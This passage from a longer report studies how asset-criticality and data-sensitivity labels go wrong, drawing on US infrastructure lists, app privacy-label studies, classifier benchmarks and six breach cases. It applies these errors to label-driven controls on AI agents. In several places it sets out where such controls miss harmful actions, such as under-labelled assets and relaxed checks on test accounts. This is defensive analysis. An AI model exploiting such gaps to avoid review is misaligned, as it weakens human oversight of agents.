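After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began listing the country's critical infrastructure, partly to help decide where to spend money on protection. It started in 2003 with 160 nationally critical assets, soon expanded the list to 1,849 and then asked the states for more. The list had 77,069 entries by January 2006, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006). They included a petting zoo, a bean festival, a bourbon festival and a mule parade. Only 399 of the 3,773 malls listed met DHS's criterion of more than one million square feet.

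DHS replied that the database was an inventory from which staff would later select the critical assets for each purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* notes that many critics had assumed it was a list of the most critical assets. A separate field recorded whether each asset was nationally significant, with 14% of entries marked yes, 42% no and 43% undetermined. A petting zoo marked "no" in that field is correctly labelled. The inspectors still objected that staff would have to filter out such entries for every analysis and that they weakened confidence in the database. A control on AI agents that treated every listed asset as critical would make the same mistake as the critics.

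The states' totals were hard to compare. Indiana had 8,591 entries, the most of any state, while New York had 5,687 and California had 3,212. Indiana listed 41 tall buildings, while Illinois, which includes Chicago, listed 28. New York entered 739 subway stations separately, but California entered the San Francisco Bay Area's entire rail system as one item. As with control centres, people disagreed about what counts as one asset.

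The database was long and contained many trivial entries, but it also left out important assets. New York supplied only 2% of the entries for banking and finance. Virginia submitted 2,126 schools, while Florida submitted none, although schools serve as shelters in natural disasters. Some state officials worried that they had submitted too few assets.

The evidence that the states padded their lists to win grants is weak. The inspectors mainly blamed vague guidance and DHS's encouragement to submit anything that seemed important. State officials often didn't know that the 2003 submissions had ended up in a national database. Federal grant managers made only limited use of the database in fiscal year 2005 because they didn't know it well or didn't trust it, although they relied on it more the following year.

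### The shorter list that followed

DHS also developed a much more selective list, which CISA now manages. An asset qualifies for the top level only if its loss would pass set thresholds for at least two of four kinds of harm: deaths, economic damage, length of evacuation and damage to national security. In May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them at the top level, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

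This list is more clearly linked to money, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) counts each state's entries when it estimates the state's terrorism risk for grants. CISA officials told GAO that this encourages states to submit as many assets as they can, often including borderline cases. States nominated 421 assets between fiscal year 2018 and May 2021, but CISA rejected most of them, usually because the state had not sufficiently documented the economic damage, deaths or length of evacuation. After removals, the list grew by only 38 entries over that period. Someone other than the beneficiary checks the evidence for this list, whereas the National Asset Database accepted every asset the states submitted.

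The financial incentive to add entries also seems weak. The list accounts for about 10% of the grant formula. FEMA officials said that the number of entries was not strongly correlated with a state's risk score, and that legal minimums for each state limit how much of the money depends on risk. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2021, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories submitted anything in any single year. More would probably have done so if a listing brought in much money.

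CISA staff found assets that had stopped operating but had not been reported as closed by state officials. A state has no financial reason to report a closure if each entry counts in its favour, whereas a utility that closes a power plant has a strong reason to take it off its list. Incentives can therefore affect how quickly people correct stale labels as well as which labels they choose initially.

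Precise thresholds didn't make the list reliable, because people compared them with estimates of harm. One CISA adviser, who had two weeks to check dozens of assets, called these estimates "a total guess". CISA's headquarters said that regional staff only had to confirm that the assets were still operating under similar conditions, which means they were not checking the estimates.

The programme also assessed assets too much in isolation. Water sector officials said that the list could include a major hospital but not the water system, even though the hospital would have to evacuate without it. CISA officials said that the failure of one large transformer might not meet the thresholds, but an attack on many transformers with the same weakness could have national effects. Assante had described this problem in the power grid 13 years earlier. Nine of the 12 CISA regional advisers and all ten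 infrastructure representatives GAO interviewed questioned the programme's relevance or usefulness.

CISA has since reviewed the thresholds and decided to keep them, according to a GAO update. CISA's guidance for fiscal year 2025 allows states to nominate assets based on a cyberattack. CISA also planned to let states confirm that their listed assets were still in operation, which could help remove stale entries.

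### European banks' technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The register records which business functions the suppliers support and whether the firm considers each function critical. In 2024, European regulators ran a trial in which firms submitted draft registers. Only 6.5% passed every data quality check, according to the consultancy EY.

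There were 116 checks, so a submission could fail because of one small mistake. Half of the submissions that did not pass every check failed five or fewer, but about 47% of all submissions failed more than five. The results don't show how many criticality labels were wrong, because a completed field can still hold the wrong answer.

In the trial, firms reported over 18,000 functions and rated 80% of them critical. DORA sets stricter contract requirements for suppliers that support critical functions, so this share is surprising if stricter requirements discourage firms from labelling functions critical. EY plausibly suggests that firms may have collected information on critical functions first and submitted only that. If the trial covered every critical function but only half of all functions, the true share would be 40%. A high share of critical labels can therefore be a sign of missing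 entries rather than over-labelling.

Firms in Ireland were due to submit complete registers in April 2025. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* states that the bank improved its website for the next annual round to show several errors at once and describe them more precisely, so that firms would need fewer attempts. More files should then pass the checks, but a firm with a wrong criticality label would receive no error message.

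### Inventories of federal AI systems

US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. These registers are the most relevant to AI agents, because an agency's own agents may belong in them. GAO examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five gave complete information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

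More recent audits have found similar problems. In March 2026, GAO reported that over a quarter of the entries in the tax agency's inventory did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Several AI tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases were missing from the inventory. Officials at the Small Business Administration could not explain to GAO why the agency had published no inventory until March 2026, citing staff turnover and a lack of records.

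Officials at the US Small Business Administration (SBA) believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI uses to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. They may have been right, since the agency's first inventory listed only seven uses, all still in early development, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. But outsiders could not check, because the agency had not published even an empty inventory.

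Since April 2025, White House guidance has also told agencies to identify "high-impact" uses, broadly those whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must apply extra safeguards to these uses, including testing and human oversight, so an agency that chooses the label creates work for itself, much as utilities did under NERC's first standards. These audit findings concern missing entries and blank fields, so they don't show how often the high-impact label is wrong. The tax agency's missing tools are still a warning, because software that helps build criminal cases is likely to qualify as high-impact.

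### When one label brings both work and money

The power grid and grant list examples are consistent with the idea that organisations understate criticality when a critical label brings duties and overstate it when the label brings money. But this is not direct evidence, because no one compared similar organisations with and without the incentive. Unclear instructions and different ideas of what counts as one asset can explain many of the same errors.

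Inside a company, a single criticality label may give owners reasons both to overstate and to understate how critical a system is. Suppose a "high" label entitles a database's owners to daily backups and fast technical support, so they have good reason to choose it. If the company then makes agents wait for approval on high-labelled systems, the label also slows down the owners' work. Some will probably ask for a lower one, even though the database hasn't changed, and they may lose the backups as well. An error rate measured before the company introduced the approval rule may therefore understate the errors afterwards. The company could avoid some of this by using one label for agents and another for backups and support.

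Assante's approach of treating everything as critical until someone shows otherwise would require people who want less checking to justify it. For agents, though, it could overload reviewers with harmless actions from the first day, as in the review-budget example. A company could sort its existing systems before turning on the control and apply the strict default only to new or unlabelled ones. It would also need someone outside the team to approve requests for a lower label, as CISA does when states ask for a higher one.

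## What data-governance research measures

To use the model of missed oversight, an organisation needs to know how many of its critical assets have labels that are too low and how quickly correct labels become wrong. Audits and registers seldom measure either. Researchers who study data governance, meaning how organisations keep track of their data and control its use, have published many seemingly suitable figures, but these concern documents, databases and phone apps that people manage, and several don't measure wrong labels.

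### How much data organisations say they can label

In Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report*, 39% of respondents said they could classify all of their organisation's data, and only 34% said they knew where all of it was. The market research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence 451 Research surveyed 3,120 security and IT professionals online in 20 countries, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Thales commissioned the survey and sells data security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

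The survey question's wording matters more than its sponsor, because a company can be able to classify all its data without having done so. A company could truthfully answer yes after labelling almost nothing, while another might answer no because of one forgotten archive. The 39% is also a share of respondents, not files, so it can't be used as the under-labelling rate.

A respondent's confidence also depends on their job. Among chief executives, presidents and managing directors, 78% said their organisation had never had a breach on its own premises, compared with 58% of all respondents. If senior people don't hear about breaches, they probably don't hear about missing labels either. Defense Department organisations likewise reported fewer marking errors than the department's auditors found.

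An admission of ignorance is better evidence, because respondents have little reason to make one up. At many of the organisations whose respondents did not claim they could classify everything, an agent will probably come across unlabelled data, so it matters a great deal how the control treats a blank label by default. Thales also found that organisations use an average of five tools to discover and classify data. Two tools may label the same file differently, and somebody has to decide which label the control uses.

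### Turnover in cloud services and ownership records

Some companies have measured change directly instead of relying on surveys. For a 2023 report on attack surfaces, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked the internet-facing cloud services of 250 organisations for six months. On average, more than 20% of the services changed each month. The typical figure was 27% in transport and logistics and 22% in the US federal government.

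The 20% monthly figure measures turnover in the services themselves, so it can't be used directly as the model's rate of change. It includes new services, which have no old labels to go stale. The same short-lived services may also account for much of the turnover, and most technical changes don't change a service's importance. If the figure were used anyway, with a random fifth of services changing every month, only 7% would be unchanged after a year, and the freshness formula would make 65% of labels stale on average under an annual review.

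The figure is more useful for estimating how many assets are unlisted. If an organisation updates its inventory once a month, up to a fifth of its internet-facing services could be missing from the inventory or different from their entries just before the update. New services also seem riskier than old ones. At most organisations, over 45% of serious cloud exposures in a given month were on services that had not been there the month before. Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Risk Cloud Exposures Surge Due to Rapid Service Growth* describes a later Unit 42 report, in which organisations added over 300 services a month and these contributed to nearly 32% of such exposures. Palo Alto Networks sells software that finds unlisted services, so it has an interest in these results too.

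Facebook has published figures on another inventory field, the owner. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a system that recommends owners for files, database tables and other software assets. Ownesty collects logs of who has worked with an asset and suggests an owner, whom a person can accept or reject. It learns from these decisions. Its developers favour simple decision trees so that staff can understand why it suggests someone.

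For scheduled data pipelines, one important type of asset, Facebook recorded about 10,000 owner changes in four months among about 100,000 pipelines, or about 0.3 changes per pipeline per year. This rate doesn't show how quickly ownership records normally go out of date, because Facebook was making a special effort to clean up its records at the time and on some days changed several hundred owners at once. Many of these changes probably corrected records that had been wrong for a long time. The count also leaves out pipelines whose owner should have changed but didn't.

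Until an organisation has its own figure, 0.3 a year is a reasonable guess at how quickly approval requests start going to the wrong person.

### Privacy labels in app stores

App stores offer the best evidence on how labels age, because researchers can collect the same labels repeatedly and, with some effort, compare them with what the apps do. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their new and updated apps collect. Google followed with a similar requirement in July 2022. These declarations resemble the data-classification labels that a team fills in to get its product released.

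Balash, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, collected 50 snapshots of about 1.6 million apps between July 2021 and October 2022. By the end, 1,110,448 apps had a label, but developers had changed the broad types of data use declared for only 18,698 of them (1.7%), though many of the labels were less than a year old.

Whether a label has changed does not show whether it is correct. U-Haul, a vehicle rental company, declared that its app collected no data, although customers used it to create accounts and pay for rentals. The company changed the label in May 2022 but still left out contact and payment details. In October 2021, First Command Bank replaced a detailed label with a declaration that its app collected nothing, although customers continued to use the app to transfer money.

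Developers seem to take less care with a label when they must add it to release a new version. Half of the apps that added a label along with a new version declared that they collected no data, compared with 42% of those that added one voluntarily. Balash and colleagues did not check the labels against the apps' behaviour, so part of this gap may reflect real differences between the apps.

Google's labels changed much more. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of apps updated theirs at least once between June 2022 and May 2023. The two studies are hard to compare because Khandelwal and colleagues counted more detailed changes and Google's deadline fell within their study period. About 45,000 apps switched from declaring no data collection to declaring some, and 44,000 switched the other way. So many opposite changes suggest that developers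 were still working out what the form meant.

Developers' emails to the researchers support this. Some had not updated the label after changing the app. Some reused answers that had passed Google's review before, and one administrator had ticked the wrong box because they didn't understand the word "ephemerally". Others declared every kind of data because they believed Google only looked for undeclared collection. A company that checks only for labels that are too low may likewise find its own teams setting them too high.

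To find out how often correct labels become wrong, researchers have to test the apps as well. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, ran popular free Android apps automatically and recorded what data each app accessed and sent. They repeated this for the same 4,157 apps in March and June 2023:

| Between March and June 2023 | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label matched in March but not in June | 72 of 794 | 9.1% |
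| Label did not match in March but did in June | 81 of 3,363 | 2.4% |

About 81% of the apps had a mismatch in each month. Developers corrected some labels between the two months, but other labels went wrong fast enough to keep the share from falling. If both continued at these rates indefinitely, the share with a mismatch would settle at about 79%, close to what the researchers observed.

Losing 9.1% of correct labels in three months corresponds to a rate of about 0.38 a year. At that rate, with an annual review, the freshness formula gives an average of 17% of labels stale, compared with 9% at the model's invented rate of 0.2. The 9.1% loss is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the model's rate of change.

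The estimate is still rough. The software used each app for only five minutes, so a feature that it missed in March and reached in June would look like a label that had become wrong. Arkalakis and colleagues also counted any undeclared access to data as a mismatch, although Google doesn't require developers to declare data that stays on the phone. One undeclared item was enough to count an app as mismatched, and mismatched apps declared on average about 64% of what they should have. App developers also add advertising and analytics code whose behaviour they may not know. An internal database probably changes more slowly, so I would treat 0.38 as a high estimate for company systems.

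The form also affects the answer. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, in which 60% declared different practices on the two systems. Some apps may really behave differently on each, but a company that merges two inventories with different definitions should expect similar conflicts.

### Disagreement between human reviewers

Even a label that a careful expert assigned today may be wrong. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) describes two lawyers who independently reviewed the same 447 paragraphs of US government records for internal advice that an agency may withhold from the public. They agreed on 83% of the paragraphs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

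The lawyers then discussed the 75 paragraphs on which they differed and agreed on an answer for each. Their revisions make it possible to work out how often each had been wrong by the final standard:

| First judgement | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Protected paragraph marked as ordinary (of 222) | 58 (26%) | 4 (2%) |
| Ordinary paragraph marked as protected (of 225) | 2 (1%) | 11 (5%) |

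Both lawyers were qualified and read the same text, yet one under-labelled at 14 times the other's rate. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials about to announce a policy, so a single difference of interpretation probably caused many of the errors. A short written rule about talking points might have prevented them. The true error rates may be higher, because the lawyers had no reason to revisit paragraphs that both had misjudged.

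Agreement can be much lower. In *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), three people judged 1,073 sentences from documents in a legal case involving the chemicals company Monsanto. All three agreed on only 66% of the sentences (kappa 0.33), even though they had received an introduction to the case and attended a workshop.

High agreement can also be misleading. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting personal information, reports 90.5% agreement on how sensitive each item was but a kappa of only 0.25, because chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. When nearly every item belongs in the same tier, two people will usually agree if they choose that tier without reading the items. A company that asks a second person to check its criticality labels could get similarly misleading agreement, because most of its systems aren't critical.

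### How well software detects sensitive data

Few organisations can pay people to read every file. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Risks Start with Poor Data Visibility* reports that 37% of respondents to a survey about documents, messages and logs planned to use AI for classification and labelling. Tests of such software usually report recall, the share of sensitive items that the software flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are sensitive.

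Established tools such as Google's Cloud DLP and Microsoft's Presidio look for types of data, such as names and phone numbers, so they treat a company's public address like a person's home address. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) used language models to take context into account. A model first identified the type of data in a table column from the column's name and five values. If the type was sensitive, the model then received the table's headings and sample rows and judged whether the column was sensitive in that table.

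In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested models on 4,502 sentences from the collection of White House records that the two lawyers had worked on. The table also includes BERT, an older language model that other researchers had trained for this task.

| Data | Software | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns with personal data | Google Cloud DLP | 0.53 | 0.63 |
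| Columns with personal data | Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Columns with personal data | GPT-4o-mini, with context | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Columns with personal data | Qwen3 14B, with context | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Sentences with internal advice | BERT | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Sentences with internal advice | Qwen3.5 9B, instructions with the best recall | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Sentences with internal advice | Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions with the best recall | 0.55 | 0.81 |

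These models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones are now available. But results varied widely with the instructions, even for a single model. Qwen3.5 9B found 80% of the sensitive sentences when it had to reason in steps and received difficult examples. When two or three copies of the model voted, they found only 40%, although precision rose to 0.77. An organisation that adds a vote to make its labels more reliable could end up with many more under-labels.

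Context from outside the file can have a similar side effect. Telkamp and Hulsebos also tested 23 tables of humanitarian data, nine of which contained sensitive information. When GPT-4o-mini received the data-sharing rules for the region, its precision rose from 0.47 to 0.69 and it still found every sensitive table. The same rules raised the precision of the smaller Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.78, but its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.78 because it missed two of the nine sensitive tables.

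An average can also hide a serious weakness. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that Presidio detected email addresses perfectly. It also found every sensitive date, but its precision on dates was 0.13, so it masked about seven harmless items for each correct one. A control on agents depends most on detecting the most sensitive items. In the REDACT benchmark, Presidio found only 7% of these, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%.

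The test data also contain label errors. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers checked their own detector's apparent mistakes and found that many were label errors in the dataset. Developers who grade their own software may be generous, but outside results can be misleading too. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.63 for the same detector, but tested it on only 100 artificial examples built from seven templates.

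### Labels that decide who may read a file

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a label-driven control on an AI system. An assistant can fetch an organisation's documents only through a gate, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to each document's label. The label gives the document's sensitivity tier and the roles that may receive it. For sensitive tiers, the gate also checks that the requester has an assigned relationship with the person concerned, such as a nurse with a patient. The gate never reads the document itself or the wording of the request.

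When people wrote the labels, the gate made the intended decision for all 2,520 combinations of 24 requesters and 105 documents from an invented clinic. This confirms that the gate applied the labels correctly, since the same labels defined the right answers. Six language models then wrote the labels, in seven configurations. The models chose the correct tier for 78% to 86% of documents, but the worst configuration gave the correct list of roles for only 23%.

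The gap makes sense because a document's text is good evidence of what it contains, but the clinic has to decide who may read it. Criticality labels have the same problem. A model may recognise that a database holds orders, but it may not be able to tell from the tables whether the company could keep operating without that database.

The models were also inconsistent. When a model labelled the same documents five times with the same instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions (at most 5%) changed, depending on the configuration. A company that labels its files once would not know which of its decisions could have come out differently. Larger models, more reasoning and majority votes did not solve the problem. A model had written the clinic's documents from instructions that included the intended label, so real documents may be harder to label.

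Thornton and colleagues also used 214 cases of medical information sharing drawn from US court decisions. The best configuration was right in 87.8% of them but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Allowing every disclosure would have been right in 90.7% of cases, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when the cases that matter are rare.

### When sensitive files are rare

When sensitive files are rare, a classifier can also label many ordinary files as sensitive. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) introduced a test set of 16,000 diplomatic cables, of which 52.4% were sensitive. BERT classified 89% of the cables correctly, according to *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026). If a company used it on 100,000 files and it classified 89%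 of the sensitive files and 89% of the ordinary files correctly, it would mislabel 11,000. If few of the files were sensitive, most of those errors would be ordinary files labeled as sensitive.

If p is the share of files that are sensitive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless files that the software flags, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Here r is 89% and f is 11%.

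| Share of files that are sensitive | Sensitive files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4%, as in the test | 46,636 | 5,236 | 90% |
| 10% | 8,900 | 9,900 | 47% |
| 1% | 890 | 10,890 | 8% |

The software is equally good in every row, but when 1% of files are sensitive, about one in 13 flagged files is sensitive. Test sets tend to leave out data in which sensitive items are rare. Following earlier researchers, Larooij and Graus excluded a batch in which only 8% of sentences were sensitive, compared with 29% in the rest. If its error rates stayed the same, Qwen3.5 9B's precision would fall from 0.54 to about 0.20 in such a batch.

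Good precision on rare data requires a very low false-positive rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares personal-data detectors, each set to flag at most 0.25% of harmless text from ordinary chatbot conversations. The researchers' own detector found 98.6% of credit card numbers, while two rivals found 71% and 82%. If the best detector performed equally well on the 100,000 files, of which 1% are sensitive, it would flag 986 correctly and about 248 wrongly, a precision of 80%. It may do worse on internal advice or trade secrets, which don't have a fixed format as credit card numbers do.

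### Using these error rates in the model

Recall can stand in for part of the model, because the under-labelling rate is 1 minus recall. With the model's invented catch rates of 90% in the strict tier and 10% in the light one, the measured rates give these results:

| Who or what assigned the label | Under-labelling rate | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer B, government records | 2% | 11% |
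| Qwen3 14B, table columns | 6% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, sentences | 20% | 26% |
| Reviewer A, government records | 26% | 31% |
| Google Cloud DLP, table columns | 37% | 40% |
| Presidio, most sensitive personal data | 93% | 84% |

The rows can't be used to rank people against software, because the tasks differ. They are also based on the assumption that agents handle every sensitive item equally often. None of the studies measured criticality labels on servers or databases, so the under-labelling rate for those is still a guess.

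The false-positive rate can serve as the over-labelling rate if it is measured on the same unit that the control protects, such as a file. Precision is unsuitable because it varies with how common sensitive data are. The published figures for Qwen3.5 9B imply that it flagged about 27% of harmless sentences. If a file is labelled sensitive whenever any of its sentences is flagged, and the errors are independent, a harmless file of ten sentences has a 96% chance of being labelled too high.

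If the classifier from the file example labelled the 10,000 actions in the review-budget example, it would put 445 of the 500 critical actions in the strict queue, along with 1,045 harmless ones. Staff would reach about 299 critical actions, compared with 401 under the original labels, which put fewer critical actions in the queue but also far fewer harmless ones. A company choosing a classifier for its agents would need to measure the false-positive rate on its own files to tell which labels would let staff reach more critical actions.

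## Breach reports in which a system was misjudged

Error rates for labels don't show how often a wrong label leads to harm. Breach reports trace the causes of harm that has already happened, and some describe in detail what staff believed about the system that leaked. Human attackers or ordinary staff caused the six breaches below. No AI agents were involved, and most of the harm was leaked data.

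Each case raises the same four questions: what the staff or their records took the asset to be, what it actually was, which safeguard depended on that belief, and whether a correct label would have stopped the harm. The table answers the first three, although some of the beliefs have to be inferred from what people did. The cases are ordered by how directly the official or company account attributes the harm to the misjudgement.

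| Breach | What people assumed | What was true | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax agency, repeat leak | Correcting the public server had solved the problem | A staging server still held the private forms | The clean-up after the first leak |
| Equifax, 2017 | An old consumer system did not use a faulty component | It did | The order to install a fix |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A key for consumer accounts could not open business email | It could | The check on who may read a mailbox |
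| US Marshals Service, 2023 | A standalone system could stay outside the normal IT rules | It held 15 terabytes of sensitive data | The Justice Department's security oversight |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | A test account needed less protection | It led to an app with access to company systems | Sign-in security |
| Optus, 2022 | A dormant interface needed no attention | Anyone on the internet could reach it, and it gave out customer data | The repair of a known coding error |

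### Tax forms on a staging server

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must publish redacted copies of a tax form that charities file about their business income. In September 2021, it began using a vendor's automated process to publish them. A coding error also exposed other tax-exempt organisations' forms, including names, addresses and phone numbers, until a private company reported the problem in August 2022. According to OMB's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), the White House budget office's summary of federal security incidents, the IRS and the vendor corrected the code on the public server, but nobody deleted the wrong forms from the staging server, and the same data were exposed a second time.

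The leftover data is the only cause OMB gives for the second leak, so the link between misjudgement and harm is unusually clear. The clean-up team needed to know that the staging server held private forms and that the forms could reach the public site from there. A correct data-classification label would probably have prompted someone to delete the forms. A correct environment label would not have helped, because the machine was a staging server.

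A control that relaxes its checks on staging systems could let an agent make the same mistake. The control would work better if it checked where the data is going as well as where it is stored.

### Equifax's two lists

On 7 March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used component for web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Two days later the security team at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, emailed more than 400 people and told anyone using Struts to install the fix within 48 hours. According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, the company's IT and security teams kept separate lists of applications, and Equifax was later surprised to learn that its Automated Consumer Interview System (ACIS) used Struts.

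A scan on 15 March should have caught the omission but found no vulnerable systems, although attackers had first exploited the flaw on 10 March, according to TechTarget. Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018) attributes the scanner's failure to find ACIS to the directory it searched. More than a month after the announcement, attackers reached Equifax's internal databases through ACIS.

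An audit in 2015 had already found that Equifax had no comprehensive asset inventory. *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rips into Equifax* (2019) reports the subcommittee's conclusion that the lack of an inventory made it difficult or impossible for the company to know whether its networks contained vulnerabilities. Equifax ran no follow-up audit, and several of the problems found in 2015 remained two years later.

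The email only worked if the people responsible for each system knew which components it used. A correct entry for ACIS would probably have led someone to install the fix before the attackers reached the databases. It might not have stopped the first intrusion, which happened on 10 March, a day before the 48-hour deadline. A correct criticality label would have made no difference, since Equifax didn't take criticality into account when it installed fixes.

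An accurate inventory would also have exposed the faulty scan, because it would have listed ACIS as using Struts while the scanner found no Struts anywhere. Since both the inventory and the scan were incomplete, the empty result seemed to show that no system was vulnerable.

The harm here came from a missed step, which a risk-tiered control on an agent is not designed to detect. Suppose Equifax had given an agent the security team's list and asked it to fix every application that used Struts. The control could have checked each command correctly, and the agent could have truthfully reported finishing the list, while ACIS remained vulnerable.

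### A consumer key that opened government email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, traces the breach to a stolen signing key in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Anyone with such a key can forge the digital passes that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has signed in.

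Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only. Business and government accounts used different keys from a separate system. Microsoft later set up a common service that listed the active keys of both kinds, but did not properly update the software that applications used to tell the keys apart. Some applications, including email, then accepted a pass signed with either kind of key.

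The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but ran into problems with the consumer system. Microsoft changed consumer keys by hand, and stopped changing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The responsible teams got no automatic alerts about the age of the active keys.

The label "consumer" was therefore correct, and the mail system failed to act on it. This is the same kind of failure as the Copilot fault, in which the software ignored correct "Confidential" labels in two folders. Relabelling the key would not have stopped the forgeries, but retiring it on time would have, because servers reject anything signed with a retired key. When Microsoft invalidated the key in June 2023, the attackers switched to phishing almost immediately.

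The State Department discovered the breach through a label-independent control, meaning one that works the same whatever the key's label is. Its security staff had recorded which applications normally opened which mailboxes, and an alert reported departures from that pattern. The department had paid for a premium licence to get the necessary logs, spent three years learning what normal access looked like, and investigated earlier false alarms from the same rule. It noticed the intruders only after they had been reading email for weeks. A similar alert could compare an agent's actions with its usual work, but it might come too late to prevent a deletion.

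The Cyber Safety Review Board blames a "cascade" of avoidable errors and Microsoft's security culture. The failure to tell the two kinds of key apart was necessary for the breach, and so was the theft of the key. Microsoft still could not explain the theft when the review ended.

### The Marshals Service's standalone system

The US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives and protects federal courts, discovered a ransomware attack on 17 February 2023. The attackers stole more than 140 gigabytes of data and locked staff out of most of the system, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The stolen data was about 1% of the 15 terabytes the system held, but it included personal information about employees and people in legal proceedings.

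The Marshals Service publicly described the system as "standalone". According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023), a spokesperson told reporters that it was not connected to the agency's wider network and did not hold the details of people in witness protection. It did hold records about the targets of current investigations. FedScoop, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system served a secretive unit that carries out electronic surveillance.

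"Standalone" may well have been accurate. Isolation limits how far an attacker can move from one system to others, but it doesn't make the data inside less valuable, and the attackers evidently found a way in. An agent's sandbox can give the same false reassurance if it holds a copy of real customer data.

After the attack, the Justice Department found that leaders of the Marshals Service had allowed the system to bypass the agency's IT governance policies for more than a decade. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General cites the breach as an example of what can happen when security staff do not have a full view of an organisation's systems, and the department's later audit of its inventory started from this case. The audit doesn't explain how the attackers got in, so readers can't tell from it which missing safeguard would have kept them out.

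People with authority had exempted the system, and they could have done so even if every field in its record had been correct. A better label would have helped only if the department had enforced the rules that went with it. The same applies to agents when a manager can excuse a favoured project from approval requests. The system's exemption lasted long enough for most of the people involved to have changed jobs. An expiry date would at least force someone to justify an exemption again.

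The damage to operations was limited because the Marshals Service restored its most critical tools on a rebuilt system within 30 days, but it could not recover the stolen files.

### Microsoft's test account

In late November 2023, a Russian intelligence group known as Midnight Blizzard started guessing passwords for a small number of Microsoft accounts, and one guess worked. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes the account as a "legacy, non-production test tenant account" (a tenant is an organisation's separate area in the cloud). The account did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

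The attackers got from there to the company's email in four steps:

1. They found and took over an old test app that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
2. They created apps of their own.
3. They created a new user account in the corporate environment to approve those apps.
4. They used the old test app to give the new apps access to mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, more than six weeks after it began. By then, the group had read the emails of senior leaders and of legal and cybersecurity staff.

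The labels "test" and "non-production" were accurate, but if a rule had relaxed checks for test systems, an agent using that app could have reached executives' mailboxes with little oversight.

One remedy would be to apply the federal highest-value rule to access as well as to data. If R is the set of systems that an account can reach, including through other accounts and apps, then

level of the account = the highest level of any system in R.

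Under this rule, the test account and the test app would both have had the same level as the corporate email system. But in a company with highly connected systems, nearly every account can reach something important by some route, so the rule would put most accounts in the top tier and no longer help reviewers prioritise. It works best after the company has removed unnecessary connections.

Microsoft says the account lacked multifactor authentication because the tenant was old, and that company policy would require it if the same team set up the tenant today. It doesn't give the account's status as a test account as a reason. In its first public statement on the attack, Microsoft (2024) promised to apply current standards to its old systems even if that disrupted existing work. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the attackers at the first step, and it is another control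 that doesn't depend on labels, as long as the organisation requires it for every account.

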